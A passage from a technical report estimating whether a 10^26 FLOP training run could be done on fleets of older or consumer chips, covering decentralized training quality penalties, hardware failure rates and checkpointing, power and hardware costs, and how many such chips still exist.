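In another test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in a single data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would arrange better links in advance. But it is quite realistic for the owner of a scattered fleet, who has to use the existing links.

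### What separate training costs in quality

While the sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the weights loses some of what each copy learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of up to 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo on different numbers of sites. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo than with ordinary training.

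| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as models grow. In Charles and colleagues' fit, lowering loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute. Epoch AI converts their results into compute and finds that going from 1 site to 8 is like losing a third of it, so the developer needs about 1.5 times as much FLOP for the same model. If every further eightfold increase in sites also multiplies the FLOP needed by 1.5, then 10,000 sites would need about 6 times as much as one site. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

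The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results at once is

loss = 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of sites. It implies a penalty of 1.6 times for 8 sites and nearly 9 times for 10,000. But this formula assumes that the penalty is the same for models of every size, and the table shows it shrinking as models grow. When Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of sites, the curves predicted that 8 sites would match ordinary training at about 10 billion parameters and beat it above that.

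There is some reason to doubt the optimistic curves. They also predicted that training across 4 sites would match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, but in tests it was still about 0.3% worse at both 4 and 10 billion. A trillion-parameter model could therefore need anywhere from no extra compute to several times as much.

The next table applies Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 per eightfold increase to the reference fleets. It gives the number of chips needed to produce, in 100 days, a model as good as one from an ordinary 10^26 FLOP run. The middle column assumes that each reference fleet is split over as many sites as possible, with one copy of the 0.91-trillion-parameter model at each.

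| Fleet | 8 sites (1.5 times) | One model copy per site | 10,000 sites (6 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 186,000 | 440,000 (680 sites, 3.6 times) | 740,000 |
| V100 | 464,000 | 1.1 million (680 sites, 3.6 times) | 1.9 million |
| RTX 4090 | 176,000 | 325,000 (190 sites, 2.8 times) | 700,000 |

The last column is for comparison only. Holding a full copy of the model at each of ten thousand sites would take at least 1.8 million A100s, so a developer with that many sites would have to train a smaller model or split each copy across several sites.

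Only the 8-site column is near the tested range, and even there the model is 90 times larger than any that Charles and colleagues trained. They tested at most 8 sites. Douillard and colleagues tested up to 16, where they saw slightly worse results on a 2-billion-parameter model. A fleet of 680 sites is more than 40 times as many.

None of this changes whether a fleet passes the legal threshold. The A100 fleet at 680 sites would still do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if its links were fast enough, but the resulting model would only be about as good as one trained with 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre.

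### Runs over the internet so far

Several companies have trained language models over the internet. The compute figures below follow from the rule of thumb for training compute.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Shortfall from 10^26 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 times | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 times | servers of approved participants |
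| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 times | at least 8 B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 times | mostly consumer GPUs |

Prime Intellect, a start-up that organises shared training, trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. Each site ran 100 training steps on its own, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes synchronising 8-bit updates with the other sites. Nous Research trained Consilience with a method in which sites exchange data at every step but send only the most important changes.

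The largest training run over the internet, Covenant-72B, used the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Anyone with a server containing eight B200s could join. Because contributors might cheat, a program checked whether each one's update improved the model on a small sample of text. The run shows that low-communication training works with fast chips on slow links, but it didn't test slow chips.

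Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on gaming cards. It used more compute than Puro-2B, the single-site run on RTX 5090s, which took 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. There is less evidence on V100s, and it is older. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers with consumer hardware did in 22 days what would have taken a server of eight V100s more than three months. That is a little over 700 V100-days of work, while 10^26 FLOP would take 30.9 million.

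These models have improved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Consilience scored 24%, about what guessing would give, and INTELLECT-1 scored 33%. Lidin and colleagues report 67% for Covenant-72B, slightly above the 66% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. The comparison is also loose because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two teams trained on different text. Even so, it suggests that heavy compression and rare synchronization don't ruin a model with 72 billion parameters.

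### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread over many sites. The machines that generate the model's attempts at a task don't need to exchange data with each other. Each one downloads the current weights and sends back text, and a 10,000-token attempt is only about 40 KB.

Downloading the weights is the slow part. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 GB in 16-bit format. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets machines keep generating with weights that are a few updates old, often two to five, while the new ones arrive.

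Generation also takes more chip time than one would expect from its FLOP count. The chip produces one token at a time and rereads the weights from memory for each one, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. This suits the V100 and A100, which have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their compute speed, but a fleet doing only generation would still accumulate FLOP more slowly than one doing pretraining.

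INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in 2025, is the largest decentralized example. More than 800 machines generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model to learn from, and a smaller group of chips did the training. The developers discarded groups of answers in which none was better than the others, since the model learns nothing from them. As a result, generation took four times as much compute as training, so about 80% of the compute came from machines that needed very little communication.

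Kryś and colleagues note that independent tests found INTELLECT-2 slightly worse than the model it started from. They couldn't tell whether the decentralized method or a more general flaw in the training was to blame. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, at one site.

A machine that generates data still has to hold the whole model, but it needs only 2 bytes per parameter instead of the 16 needed for training. The 0.91-trillion-parameter model would take 23 A100s, 57 V100s or 76 RTX 4090s, or about half as many with 8-bit weights. Small clusters could help with a model that large, but home computers couldn't unless the model were split across several of them. The compute used for generation would count towards the 10^26 threshold, and generation is probably the part of a large run that scattered old chips could do best.

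### How fast these runs are growing

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest frontier runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. Its case for feasibility relies on methods that nobody has yet combined at scale. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it estimates that using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of each update would allow a model 8 times larger, and so 64 times the compute. Overlapping the transfers with training would allow about 4 times more compute again.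 Together, these would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, well short of 10^26. The estimate is somewhat cautious, since Covenant-72B already compresses its updates far more than this.

Finding the chips is harder. The largest active network that Epoch AI found ran at about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, and at that speed 10^26 FLOP would take about three and a half years. Judging by the size of Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI thinks decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. That would take today's largest runs to between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

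The 10^26 threshold is fixed while frontier training runs keep growing, so decentralized runs could pass it long before they catch up with the leading labs. If the 20-fold yearly growth continued from Covenant-72B, a run over the internet would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027. But recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which came out some 15 months earlier, or roughly fivefold growth per year. At that pace, a run would reach the threshold around mid-2029. Most of the growth since 2024 has also come from people with H100s and B200s, and the largest run on gaming cards is still thousands of times below the threshold.

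## How often the fleet would break down

The estimates so far leave out chip failures. In a fleet of more than 100,000 chips, some part of the hardware fails at least about twice an hour, and in ordinary training each failure stops all the chips.

### Why one failed chip stops the run

An all-reduce finishes only when every chip has sent its share of the gradients. When a chip fails, the chips that need its data have to wait, and soon the rest of the fleet does too. The failed chip also held part of one model copy's weights, and the other chips in that copy can't train without them.

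Training runs normally recover from failures using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and optimizer state. After a failure, a spare server replaces the broken one, all the chips load the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the work done since it was saved. Detecting a failure can also be slow. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a common case in which a chip reports a problem only after waiting several minutes for data. The chip that reports the problem is usually healthy, so engineers may look for the fault in the wrong place.

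If chips fail independently of each other, the average time between failures anywhere in the fleet is

failure interval = chip-hours per failure ÷ number of chips

A chip that fails once in six years seems very reliable, but 100,000 of them produce a failure every half hour.

### Meta's Llama 3 record

The best public record of failures comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family that includes Llama 3.1 405B. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 47 planned interruptions, mostly for maintenance, and 419 unexpected ones. The unexpected interruptions happened about once every three hours, or once per 50,000 chip-hours.

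About 60% of the unexpected interruptions came from the chips themselves, including 72 from memory errors. Software bugs caused 54, and switches and cables caused 35. Meta attributed 78% of the total to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software bugs don't become more common just because a fleet has more chips, so scaling up all 419 interruptions with fleet size is slightly pessimistic. Counting only the hardware problems would give one failure per 65,000 chip-hours.

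At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the A100 fleet would have a failure every 24 minutes, the RTX 4090 fleet every 26 minutes and the V100 fleet every 10 minutes. The simulated fleet of 16.8 million GTX 580s would have one every 11 seconds, or about every two or three training steps.

The total number of failures depends on chip-hours, so a smaller fleet that runs for longer has just as many. A 10^26 FLOP run at 30% utilization would have about 6,000 failures on A100s and 15,000 on V100s. But in a smaller fleet, each failure leaves fewer chips idle.

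### How much time failures cost

Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If each save stops training for c seconds, the chips train for t seconds between saves, and the failure interval is M, the share of time lost is about

c/t + t/(2M)

The second term is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when t = √(2cM), a result known as the Young-Daly rule. Adding the time R that each restart takes gives

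share of time lost ≈ √(2c/M) + R/M

If each save takes 60 seconds, the A100 fleet would save every 7 minutes and lose 29% of its time to saves and repeated work. With 5-second saves, it would save every 2 minutes and lose 8%. Restarts of 5 minutes each would add another 21% in either case, so they cause most of the loss when saves are fast.

The rule works only if the failure interval is much longer than both a save and a restart. For V100s with 60-second saves, it gives a loss of 97%, which is far too high because the approximation adds up losses that overlap. Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, derive an exact version that also allows for failures during a restart. Their formula simplifies to

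share of time kept = (1 − t/M) × e^(−R/M)

where t is now the exact best time between saves, slightly shorter than the Young-Daly value. The table shows both versions for a 5-minute restart.

| Fleet | Failure interval | Time lost, 60-second saves (rule / exact) | Time lost, 5-second saves (rule / exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 24 minutes | 49% / 40% | 29% / 25% |
| V100 | 10 minutes | 97% / 63% | 65% / 48% |
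| RTX 4090 | 26 minutes | 47% / 39% | 28% / 24% |

The GTX 580 fleet would get no useful training time under either version, because the chance of completing a 5-minute restart without another failure would be less than one in a trillion.

### How fast a save and a restart can be

A checkpoint of the 0.91-trillion-parameter model takes up about 10.9 TB, at 12 bytes per parameter. Meta's storage could write about 2 TB per second, so it would save the checkpoint in 5 or 6 seconds. Most owners of old chips would have slower storage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s whose storage could write at most 250 GB per second but averaged 16% of that, or 40 GB per second, during saves. At that speed, saving the checkpoint would take four and a half minutes.

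The owner also has to limit each save to one copy of the model's state. If every server writes its own memory to shared storage, saves take longer as the fleet grows. Graziani and colleagues point out that the chip-hours used by each save then grow with the square of the number of servers.

Meta's A100 clusters saved and restarted much more slowly than the Llama 3 run. Kokolis and colleagues put a typical save at about 5 minutes and a restart at 5 to 20. If the A100 reference fleet took 5 minutes to save and 5 to restart, it would lose 60% of its time. With 20-minute restarts, it would lose nearly 80%.

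Smaller teams have often been slower still. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers usually restarted failed runs by hand, because their training software couldn't recover automatically. One team lost a lot of progress on a 104-billion-parameter model because it had to restart from old checkpoints. A month later, it saved more often while training a 123-billion-parameter model and lost less. On Lablup's cluster, automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes apart, but only a third of the retry chains ended in a working run. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours by hand. With stops that long, a fleet that fails every 24 minutes would get almost nothing done.

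Slow restarts also limit how many chips are worth having. Past a certain fleet size, adding chips slows the run because the time lost to extra failures outweighs the added computing power. By the exact formula, ignoring the time spent on saves, that size is the chip-hours per failure divided by the restart time. This gives 600,000 chips with 5-minute restarts and about 270,000 with 11-minute restarts, and the V100 reference fleet is larger than the second figure.

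### Failure rates in A100 clusters

Kokolis and colleagues analysed eleven months of data from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 A100s between them, covering over 150 million chip-hours. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days, or one per 29,500 chip-hours at eight chips per server. The smaller had 2.34, or one per 82,000 chip-hours. Meta's H100 failure rate lies between the two.

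They project a failure every 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, for a job on 131,072 chips, slightly more than the A100 reference fleet has. They checked the projection only against jobs of up to about 4,000 chips. Their figure of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-chip jobs doesn't fit the rest, because the larger cluster's failure rate implies about 29 hours at that size and 7 hours for 4,096 chips.

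The failure rate in the larger cluster also varied over time, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days. A driver bug caused most failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. At the worst rate, the A100 fleet would have a failure every 5 minutes.

The best-known A100 run with serious trouble is Meta's training of OPT-175B, a language model, on 992 chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, or about one per 8,300 chip-hours. The run took about 57 days, but at the chips' speed while training it should have taken about 25. *ReviveMoE* (2026) puts the time spent dealing with failures at 56%, which is the same gap as a share of the 57 days. The gap probably includes some delays unrelated to hardware. The 2024 survey also reports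 that another cluster of over 1,000 A100s had a failure every one to two days, which is much closer to Meta's later rates.

The next table compares these records and includes the Frontier supercomputer, whose AMD chips date from 2021. Graziani and colleagues estimate one failure per 50,000 server-hours for its four-chip servers. They call this rate a slight underestimate because some jobs fail without a server failing. Frontier mostly runs scientific simulations, which may stress the chips differently from language-model training.

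| Record | Chips | Chip-hours per failure | Failure interval for 124,000 such chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 8,300 | 4 minutes |
| Larger Meta research cluster | about 16,000 A100s | 29,500 | 14 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster (2025) | 504 B200s | 39,000 | 19 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 50,000 | 24 minutes |
| Smaller Meta research cluster | about 8,000 A100s | 82,000 | 40 minutes |
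| Frontier | about 37,600 MI250Xs | 200,000 | 97 minutes |

The A100's failure rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, even leaving out OPT-175B and Frontier. If each save takes 5 seconds and each restart takes 5 minutes, the A100 fleet would lose 17% of its time at the smaller Meta cluster's failure rate and 37% at the larger one's.

Few of these failures destroy a chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tracked 448 A100s at the University of Illinois for 895 days, and the operators replaced only four. The A100 reference fleet would lose about 125 chips in 100 days at that rate. But the Illinois system logged 14,821 serious errors over the 895 days, about one every 1.4 hours.

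Most of those errors wouldn't stop a training run. More than half were memory-addressing errors, which faulty user programs can also cause, and only about half of the errors on the links between chips made a job fail. The worst type came from a small processor on the A100 that takes over work from the driver. Almost all of its 3,857 errors left the chip unusable until someone reset it, and in one case the server was out of service for 23 hours. Newer drivers may help, since Kokolis and colleagues traced a burst of the same errors to a software change that a patch later fixed.

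### V100s and the effect of age

The V100 figures above assume Meta's H100 rate also applies to V100s. Earlier research on V100s, including those in Summit, concentrated on memory errors, according to Cui and colleagues, but a training run also stops for many other reasons.

The V100 recovers less well from memory errors than the A100. When a V100 finds an error it can't correct, it stops the job and needs a reset. An A100 can often confine the damage to the program using the faulty memory and later replace the bad row with one of its 512 spares, whereas a V100 can retire only 64 pages of memory. Confining the damage helps other users of the server, but a synchronized training run would still stop because it is the program that crashes.

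New hardware also fails more often. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models trained on a cluster before it went into service, says that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs. Epoch AI likewise says that manufacturing and installation faults are more common in new hardware. Old chips are past this stage, but anyone who installs second-hand ones in new servers would face the installation problems again.

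Wear, by contrast, makes chips fail more often. Cui and colleagues say that repeated heating and cooling can loosen a chip's connection to its board, and Kokolis and colleagues list wear as a cause of memory errors. After two and a half years, none of the A100s in the Illinois study had run out of spare memory rows. The records above are too short to show how often chips fail in their eighth year, and the oldest V100s are already past that age.

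An owner can partly compensate by testing old servers first and leaving out the worst few per cent, which could make the failure rate much lower than the average for such machines. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators removed a server from a job. In one of Meta's research clusters, a 1,024-chip job failed and restarted 35 times.

### Gaming cards

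The failure rate for the RTX 4090 fleet also comes from H100s. The records above are all from data-centre chips in proper servers, and the largest runs on gaming cards were too small to show much about failures. The Puro-2B run used at most 96 RTX 5090s. At Meta's rate, a group that size would have about one failure every three weeks.

The clearest difference between data-centre and gaming cards is how they handle memory errors. Data-centre chips have error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data so that the chip can correct a single flipped bit and detect two. Most gaming cards don't have ECC. The RTX 4090 has an optional ECC mode, which is off by default and slows the memory somewhat.

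Without ECC, a flipped bit stays in the data. A flip in one of the last digits of a gradient makes no difference, but a flip in the part that sets the number's size can turn a tiny value into an enormous one, which can spread through the whole model at the next update. The Illinois logs can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because they leave out single-bit errors that the A100s corrected.

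ECC doesn't prevent every wrong result either. A chip can make an arithmetic error without reporting it, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to it, or one per 3.5 million chip-hours, and may have missed other cases. At that rate, the RTX 4090 fleet would have such an interruption about every 30 hours.

Developers usually find silent errors by watching for sudden jumps in the loss or gradients. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that ByteDance's system looks for a fivefold increase, by which time the error has already affected the training. The run then has to return to a checkpoint from before the error, which may not be the latest one. A run on gaming cards would have to do this more often, or use some of the cards' time for checks.

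Heat is a second problem. Gaming cards usually have fans that blow warm air around inside the case, and four RTX 4090s in one computer produce about 1.8 kW of heat. A chip that gets too hot slows itself down, and in synchronized training all the others then wait for it. Meta's Llama 3 run slowed by 1% to 2% at midday because the data centre was warmer.

Slow chips are harder to find than broken ones because they often report no error. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs had slow machines, and those jobs took 35% longer on average. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which network slowdowns from congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. These studies covered data centres, and a fleet of 29,000 gaming computers with ordinary fans would probably have more trouble with heat.

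Running all day for months also matters. Graziani and colleagues report that idle servers rarely fail, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier work may explain why one of Meta's clusters failed nearly three times as often as the other. A card's reliability during a few hours of gaming a day therefore reveals little about how it would hold up in a 100-day training run.

### Ways to lose less time

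Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that failures are manageable. It estimates that Meta lost only 2.1% of its time on Llama 3.1 405B, with a 2.5-second save about every 4 minutes. It calculates that, with the same saves, a fleet would need about 70 million GPUs before the time between failures fell to the length of a save.

That calculation leaves out restarts. Epoch AI estimates that loading a checkpoint from Meta's storage takes about 5 minutes, and a fleet of 600,000 GPUs would fail about that often. Including restarts in the Llama 3 estimate raises the lost training time from 2.1% to nearly 5%. Meta says it used more than 90% of its time for training, so the true loss could have been up to 10%, including planned maintenance.

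Epoch AI's main proposal shortens restarts by having each chip keep copies of other chips' data in memory, so that a replacement server can load what it needs from those copies instead of from storage. For the reference model, four extra copies of the checkpoint spread over 124,000 A100s take about 0.35 GB per chip, which a 200 Gbit/s link can send in a fraction of a second. Even an RTX 4090 on 10 Gbit/s Ethernet could send its share in about a third of a second.

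The data would be lost only if every server with the same piece failed at nearly the same time. If two servers held each piece, the A100 fleet would lose a piece about once in 1,600 runs, by Epoch AI's formula. The formula assumes that servers fail independently, but a power cut or a fire could stop many at once, so the owner would still need to save the data to storage occasionally. Google used a similar method to train Gemini, and Epoch AI says nobody else has demonstrated it.

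Quick recovery also needs spare servers that are already running, but these add little to the size of the fleet. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster would need 480 spares, about 0.4% of its servers, if each failed server took a day to replace. On the same assumptions, the A100 fleet would need about 60. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run that kept a larger share, with four servers in reserve for a run on 60, and the team had hardware problems almost every week. Cui and colleagues recommend 5% extra capacity, or about 6,200 more A100s for the reference fleet.

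The fleet can also keep running when some chips fail. With 242 copies of the model, losing one for a few steps removes only 0.4% of the text from each update, and the other copies could average their gradients without it. The training software has to support this, because an ordinary all-reduce waits for the missing chips. Low-communication methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let whole sites continue while another recovers. If the V100 fleet were eight separate groups, each group would fail about every 78 minutes. With 5-second saves and 5-minute restarts, the fleet would lose about 11% of its time instead of 48%. With these methods, the model may need more compute to reach the same quality.

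Large companies have already trained on about 10,000 chips without losing much time to failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance kept 97% of its training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The reference fleets are 12 to 32 times larger.

### What breakdowns do to each fleet

The table starts from the run lengths in the network check, which assume that nothing fails, because the 30% utilization already includes ordinary breakdowns. It divides each run length by the share of time the fleet would spend training, assuming 5-second saves and the Llama 3 failure rate. The RTX 4090s have 100 Gbit/s network links.

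| Fleet | Days with no failures | Days with 1-minute restarts | Days with 5-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124,000 A100s | 73 | 83 | 98 |
| 309,000 V100s | 135 | 171 | 258 |
| 117,000 RTX 4090s | 180 | 203 | 237 |

The A100 fleet can still finish in about 100 days if it saves quickly and restarts within 5 minutes. With 60-second saves, it would need about four months. The fleet can absorb the time lost to failures because its network allows utilization somewhat above 30%, and because failure rates have been measured on large A100 clusters. It would need a team that can automate recovery as well as Meta did.

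The V100 fleet could lose the most time to breakdowns, because it has two and a half times as many chips as the A100 fleet. With ordinary 5-minute restarts, the run would take eight or nine months, or about six if the network traffic overlapped perfectly with the arithmetic. Splitting the fleet into groups that can fail separately would help more than adding V100s, since each extra chip also brings more failures.

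If RTX 4090s are as reliable as H100s, slow network links remain a bigger problem for the fleet than breakdowns. With 5-minute restarts, the run would take about ten months if the cards failed twice as often as H100s, and about nineteen months if they failed five times as often. Someone assessing a fleet of gaming cards should therefore ask for its failure record over weeks of continuous training before relying on an estimate of the run's length.

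## What the fleet would cost and whether the chips exist

The three reference fleets have the same combined peak speed, but they differ greatly in power draw, chip price and chip scarcity.

### Power and electricity

At NVIDIA's ratings for maximum continuous power, the 124,000 A100s would draw about 50 MW, the 309,000 V100s 93 MW and the 117,000 RTX 4090s 53 MW. The 39,000 H100s that could do the same run would draw 27 MW.

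Servers, network equipment and cooling need power too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice the combined power rating of its chips. Much of the extra goes to the servers. NVIDIA's eight-chip A100 server can draw 6.5 kW, or about 810 W for each 400 W chip, not counting cooling.

The table doubles the chips' power ratings and assumes electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American industrial customers have paid in recent years. It includes the B200 as an example of a current chip. The best-selling version peaks at about 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and is rated at 1,200 W, so about 15,400 of them would finish the run in 100 days at 30% utilization.

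| Fleet | Chip power (MW) | With overhead (MW) | Energy over 100 days (GWh) | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124,000 A100s | 50 | 99 | 238 | $19 million |
| 309,000 V100s | 93 | 185 | 445 | $36 million |
| 117,000 RTX 4090s | 53 | 105 | 253 | $20 million |
| 39,000 H100s | 27 | 55 | 131 | $10 million |
| 15,400 B200s | 18 | 37 | 89 | $7 million |

Slow networks and breakdowns raise these bills by lengthening the run. With 5-minute restarts, the V100 fleet would need about 258 days and the RTX 4090 fleet about 237. If the chips drew full power throughout, the V100s would use about $92 million of electricity and the RTX 4090s about $48 million. Chips draw less power while they wait for data, so the real bills would be somewhat lower.

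### Buying the chips

Buyers and sellers of used chips rarely publish prices, so the estimates here rely on a rule for how fast chips lose value. Epoch AI assumes that prices fall by 30% a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s and H100s sold for half their original price two years after release.

The trend in new chips supports a similar figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release price of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled about every five years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every two years, so the price of a used chip has to fall about 29% a year to compete with new ones.

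Epoch AI puts the A100's price at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. If it fell 30% a year for three years, it would be $3,400 to $5,100 in 2026. The 80 GB version may sell for more while demand for AI chips is strong. A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2018. If it lost 25% to 35% a year, it would now sell for $320 to $1,000.

The rule doesn't work for the RTX 4090 because demand from gamers and AI users has helped keep its price up. It cost $1,599 at launch, and the estimates below use a price of $1,600 to $2,500.

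The chips also need servers and a network. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than its chips. The table's costs assume the same markup for used A100s and V100s, and one $4,000 to $6,000 computer for every four RTX 4090s.

The network is harder to buy second-hand, since a fleet this size would probably need new switches. NVIDIA's customers spend about 18 to 25 cents on networking for every dollar they spend on chips and servers. At the A100's price when new, that is $1,800 to $3,750 per chip. The table scales this range down for V100s, which have a quarter of the A100's network speed, and for RTX 4090s with 100 Gbit/s links, which have half the A100's speed.

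| Fleet | Chips ($ million) | Servers ($ million) | Network ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Cost of one run if the owner resells everything ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124,000 A100s, used | 420–630 | 160–240 | 220–470 | 800–1,300 | 90–140 |
| 309,000 V100s, used | 100–310 | 40–120 | 140–290 | 280–720 | 150–250 |
| 117,000 RTX 4090s | 190–290 | 120–180 | 100–220 | 410–690 | 130–190 |
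| 39,000 H100s, new | 860–1,170 | 330–440 | 150–290 | 1,300–1,900 | 130–190 |
| 15,400 B200s, new | 510–650 | 40–100 | 90–160 | 640–910 | 70–90 |

The last column is the electricity bill plus the value the hardware would lose during the run, at 30% a year. It uses the longer run times for the V100s and RTX 4090s, and about 100 days for the others. These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because the prices of used chips and the network are uncertain.

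The used A100 fleet would cost about as much as new B200s, or more, because it needs eight times as many chips, each with a place in a server and a network port. The V100 and RTX 4090 fleets may be cheaper to buy, but they cost more per run because they take much longer. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could shrink the B200 fleet by nearly half, but not the A100 or V100 fleets. A buyer who can get current chips therefore has no financial reason to build any of these older fleets.

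None of the totals includes a building. According to Epoch AI's data on Bitcoin mining, the power and buildings for a mining site cost about $750,000 per megawatt. At that price, a site for the V100s would add $140 million and one for the A100s $75 million. A data centre with the cooling and networking needed for training would cost much more.

A real purchase gives a rough check on the fleet's cost. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. If that money paid for the chips and the rest of the data centres, each A100 cost about $18,000 in total. The A100 reference fleet would have cost $2.2 billion at that price, so $0.8 to 1.3 billion for used equipment is plausible.

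### Renting

Someone who rents chips avoids the purchase price but pays the owner's profit. The run would take about 298 million A100-hours, 742 million V100-hours, 281 million RTX 4090-hours or 94 million H100-hours.

If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $234 million on H100s. To cost less, an A100 would have to rent for under 79 cents an hour, an RTX 4090 for under 83 cents and a V100 for under 32 cents. These limits assume every fleet reaches 30% utilization. If the V100s took 258 days, each would have to rent for under 12 cents an hour, and electricity alone costs the owner about 5 cents an hour per chip.

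Low hourly prices can also mislead an assessor, because rental marketplaces mostly offer chips in small groups at many sites, without the fast network between servers that the run needs.

### How many V100s and A100s still work

Epoch AI has estimated how many NVIDIA chips data centres had installed up to the end of 2024. It starts from NVIDIA's data-centre revenue and divides each quarter's sales among chip models according to their shares in a database of known clusters, which covers only about a fifth of the spending. It then deducts failed chips, assuming a chip lasts five years on average.

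Its results are in FLOP/s for each chip generation. Dividing by the V100's peak speed gives about 880,000 V100s at the highest point, in 2021, and 650,000 at the end of 2024. The same method gives at most about 2.9 million A100s, and 2.6 million at the end of 2024, though some of these may be other chips of the same generation.

The A100 figure is probably too high. It implies that data centres added about 1.7 million A100s in 2022. But NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, according to Epoch AI's newer data. Even if nearly all of that came from A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 each, NVIDIA would have sold only 0.75 to 1.1 million of them. The older estimate assumes that the price had already fallen steeply, so the same revenue corresponds to more chips. Correcting for this could lower the total to about 1.3 million A100s.

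The number of chips still working in 2026 depends on how long they last. If Epoch AI's five-year average lifespan applies, about 110,000 V100s and 1.8 million A100s still work, or 0.8 million A100s if the original count was too high. If the average is nine years, which Epoch AI also tests, about 770,000 V100s and almost all the A100s still work.

Nine years is probably the better estimate of how long the chips physically last, since the University of Illinois had to replace very few of its A100s. But owners often retire working chips to free up power and space for faster ones, and nobody knows how many of the retired chips they resell or scrap.

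| Chip | Ever installed | Still working in late 2026 | Share the reference fleet needs | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | about 900,000 | 110,000 to 770,000 | 40% to more than all | weak |
| A100 | 1.3 to 2.9 million | 0.8 to 2.9 million | 4% to 15% | fair |
| RTX 4090 | probably 1 to 2 million | most of them | 6% to 12% | weak |

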